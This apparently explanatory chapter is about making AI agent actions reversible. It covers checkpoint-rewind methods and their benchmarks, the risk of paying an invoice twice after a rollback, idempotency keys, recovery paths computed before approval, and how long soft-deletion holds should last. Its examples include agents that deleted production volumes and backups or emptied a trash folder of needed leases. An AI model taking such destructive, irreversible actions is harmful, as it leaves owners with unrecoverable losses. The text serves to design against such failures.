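Developers can also give the agent itself a rewind command. Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, save a checkpoint each time the model makes a decision. It consists of a pair, the agent's context (everything the model has in front of it) and the files in its workspace. When the agent judges that it is stuck, this happens:

1. The system shows it a list of earlier checkpoints, each with a short description of what happened next.
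2. The agent picks one and writes a note on what it has learned, such as which explanation turned out to be false.
3. The system restores the files and the context from that checkpoint and adds the note.
4. The agent carries on from there.

To test this, they built MettleBench, a set of 82 engineering tasks, each with a hidden checklist of related requirements. After every submission, the agent learns the first requirement it has not met. A run fails if the agent is told about the same requirement five times in a row. Without rewinding, success rates ranged from 28.0% for Kimi K2.5 to 73.2% for Qwen3.7-Max, with GPT-5.4 at 62.2% and GPT-5.4 mini at 33.7%.

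With both GPT models, AgentRewind finished more tasks than either carrying on or starting over with notes from earlier attempts. Carrying on was the first method to stop helping, which fits the idea that some early mistakes are hard to repair from the state they lead to. Adding a safety check before each action markedly worsened results with GPT-5.4 and made little difference with the smaller model.

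These results are for errors that surface quickly. In the benchmark, the agent learns after each submission that something is wrong. The storage agent wouldn't learn that anything was wrong with the leases until a clerk asked for one. Until then, it would believe it had succeeded and have no reason to rewind.

Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, reduce this dependence on the agent's own judgement. In their method, *rollback-induced reflection*, a second use of a language model reviews the run whenever the agent asks, and otherwise after a number of steps L that depends on the last review:

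L = L_min + (1 − urgency) × (L_max − L_min)

If reviews may be 3 to 15 steps apart and the reviewer rates the urgency at 0.75, the next review comes after 3 + 0.25 × 12 = 6 steps. If the run looks healthy and the reviewer rates the urgency at 0, the next review comes after 15 steps.

If the reviewer decides on a rollback, the model first narrows the problem down to a stretch of the run, then chooses the *latest* checkpoint in that stretch at which the obstacle is gone. This checkpoint is easier to find than the decisive error. In the ten-step storage log, the agent misjudged the folder of leases at step 3, but the leases existed until the system emptied the trash after step 7. With a copy of the storage from just before step 7, the agent could take the folder out of the trash and keep its work from steps 5 and 6, without anyone having to establish that the error happened at step 3.

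Across three benchmarks, the method raised average success by up to 6.57 percentage points over the methods it was compared with, depending on the model. Yu and colleagues also prove that their method's best possible result is at least as good as that of methods that restrict how far back the agent can go. This is because their method allows more options, but the proof doesn't show that the reviewer will choose well among them.

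### Why the invoice gets paid twice

Both methods restore only what they control. AgentRewind restores the agent's context and the files in the workspace but cannot undo network requests or calls to other services. This gap can cause a new error:

1. At step 20, the system saves a checkpoint. An invoice for $4,000 is waiting.
2. At step 21, the agent pays it.
3. At step 25, the agent gets stuck on something else, and the system restores the checkpoint from step 20.
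4. The agent's context again shows an unpaid invoice, so it pays another $4,000.

AgentRewind restores the results of actions before the checkpoint from a log, so it does not repeat them. But the payment came after the checkpoint, in the part of the run that the system discarded. The agent now has a record of the payment only if it mentioned it in its note. A crash can cause the same problem without a rewind if the computer fails after the bank receives the order but before the agent records the bank's response.

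In Yu and colleagues' system, the agent's memory after a rollback keeps lessons and the history of earlier attempts but leaves out claims about the current state, since "the report is in the output folder" stops being true when the system restores the folder. For payments, this rule would leave out claims that the agent still needs, because "the invoice is paid" is still true after the rollback. A safe design would therefore keep a separate list of everything the agent has done to the outside world, leave that list unchanged during rollbacks, and show it to the agent as current fact.

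Payment services offer a second protection, the *idempotency key*. An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same result as doing it once. (*Revisable by Design* uses the word more narrowly, for actions that have no effect at all.) The payer attaches a unique key to each order, and the service ignores a second order with the same key. The system should build the key from the invoice number. If the agent makes up a random key instead, the resumed agent will make up a new one, and the service will treat the second payment as a separate order.

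### Finding the way back before approval

In the systems described so far, someone looks for a way to undo the damage only after it has happened. POLAR, which scores tool calls by how reversible they are, computes a recovery path before anyone approves the action. An administrator would then see, alongside the request to empty the trash, that no other copy of the leases exists. This also helps a tired reviewer, because a warning that an action can't be undone is easier to understand than a command.

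The PocketOS case shows how the computed path could be wrong, though. Railway kept volumes deleted through its website for 48 hours, but the interface the agent used deleted them immediately. A program based only on the website's behavior would have reported a recovery window that did not exist. It might also have listed the backups without detecting that they were on the volume about to be deleted.

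The best way to test a recovery path is to use it. After his accident, Grigorev began running a test restore every day and keeping backups in more places. Few agent developers seem to offer a recovery path to test. A 2026 survey of 435 works found that only 27 (about 6%) expose any rollback mechanism.

### Moving the point of no return

Some actions are irreversible only because a system carries them out immediately. Under *soft deletion*, a deleted file is hidden but stays in storage for a fixed period, during which one command can restore it. Since the PocketOS accident, Railway has held every deletion for 48 hours, however the command is issued, and has delayed the deletion of backups too. Abdelwahab says the aim is to put the point of no return "as far away from a single click as possible". AWS's *Recycle Bin adds support for Amazon EBS Volumes* (2025) describes a similar feature that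 lets customers choose the holding period. Replit lets customers restore a production database to any moment in the last 7 or 28 days, depending on their plan.

In the 50-step storage run, the agent emptied the trash at step 13 and the clerk asked for a lease at step 40. A 30-step hold on deletion would have kept the leases until step 43. The agent would have made the same mistake, and nobody would have noticed it sooner, but the lease would still have been recoverable when the clerk asked for it.

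How long should the hold be? That depends on how long errors take to surface. Suppose an agent's 1,000 wrong deletions came to light as follows (the figures are invented):

| Time from deletion to discovery | Wrong deletions | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Up to an hour | 300 | 300 |
| An hour to 2 days | 200 | 500 |
| 2 to 7 days | 150 | 650 |
| 7 to 30 days | 150 | 800 |
| 30 to 90 days | 120 | 920 |
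| Later or never | 80 | 1,000 |

A 2-day hold would allow people to reverse 50% of these errors. Extending the hold to 30 days would raise that to 80%, saving another 300 files. Even 30 days would be too short for a delay like the 81 days before the Philadelphia police learned of the false tip.

Individual files can differ greatly from the average. If people open a spreadsheet every morning, they will notice by the next day that it is gone. If someone needs a certain lease once a year, on a random day, the chance that they look for it within 2 days of its deletion is about 0.5%, and within 30 days about 8%. A tidying agent is most likely to delete old documents that nobody has opened for years, so holding periods work worst for the files most at risk.

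An audit can make up for much of this. Suppose the administrator checks the deleted files once a week and recognises every mistake. With a 2-day hold, the audit reaches only two in seven deletions before they become permanent. If other people discover errors independently of the audit, the share of reversible errors rises from 50% to about 64%. With an 8-day hold, all of the errors are reversible, because every deleted file is still there at the next audit, with at least a day left to restore it. **A hold slightly longer than the interval between audits can therefore make more errors reversible than a much longer hold without audits.** Real administrators miss some mistakes, but one who caught three in five of the errors that nobody else had noticed within eight days would still bring the total above the 80% that the 30-day hold achieves alone.

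### What waiting costs

The cost of holding deleted files is mostly storage. If the agent deletes 100 gigabytes a day, a 30-day hold means keeping 3,000 gigabytes. At two cents per gigabyte a month, that comes to $60 a month, compared with $4 for a 2-day hold. This is very little compared with the loss of a thousand leases. But held files still take up space, so if the agent's job is to free up a full disk today, somebody will be tempted to give it a command that skips the hold. Some files should also be erased quickly. If a former tenant asks the company to erase personal data, the data could still leak during the 30-day hold.

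A hold pays for itself if

p × q × L > w

where p is the chance that the action is wrong, q the chance that someone finds this out during the hold, L the loss that they then avert and w the cost of waiting. With one wrong deletion in 1,000, a q of 0.8 and a loss of $5,000, the left side is $4 per deletion. If the agent deletes 3,000 files a month, storage costs two cents per deletion.

With emails and payments, q is the weak point. Soft deletion works because the file disappears at once, so people can notice it is gone while it is still recoverable. Leaving the file in place for 30 days and then deleting it permanently would achieve almost nothing, because nobody would notice until it was too late. Holding an outgoing email has the same defect, because the client who would have spotted the wrong deadline hasn't received the message yet.

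So a hold on emails helps only if somebody reads them during the hold, and it delays many emails for each serious mistake a reviewer could catch. If the agent sends 200 emails a day and one in 1,000 contains a serious mistake, a 2-day hold keeps 400 emails waiting at any time to give a reviewer a chance to catch one bad email every five days.
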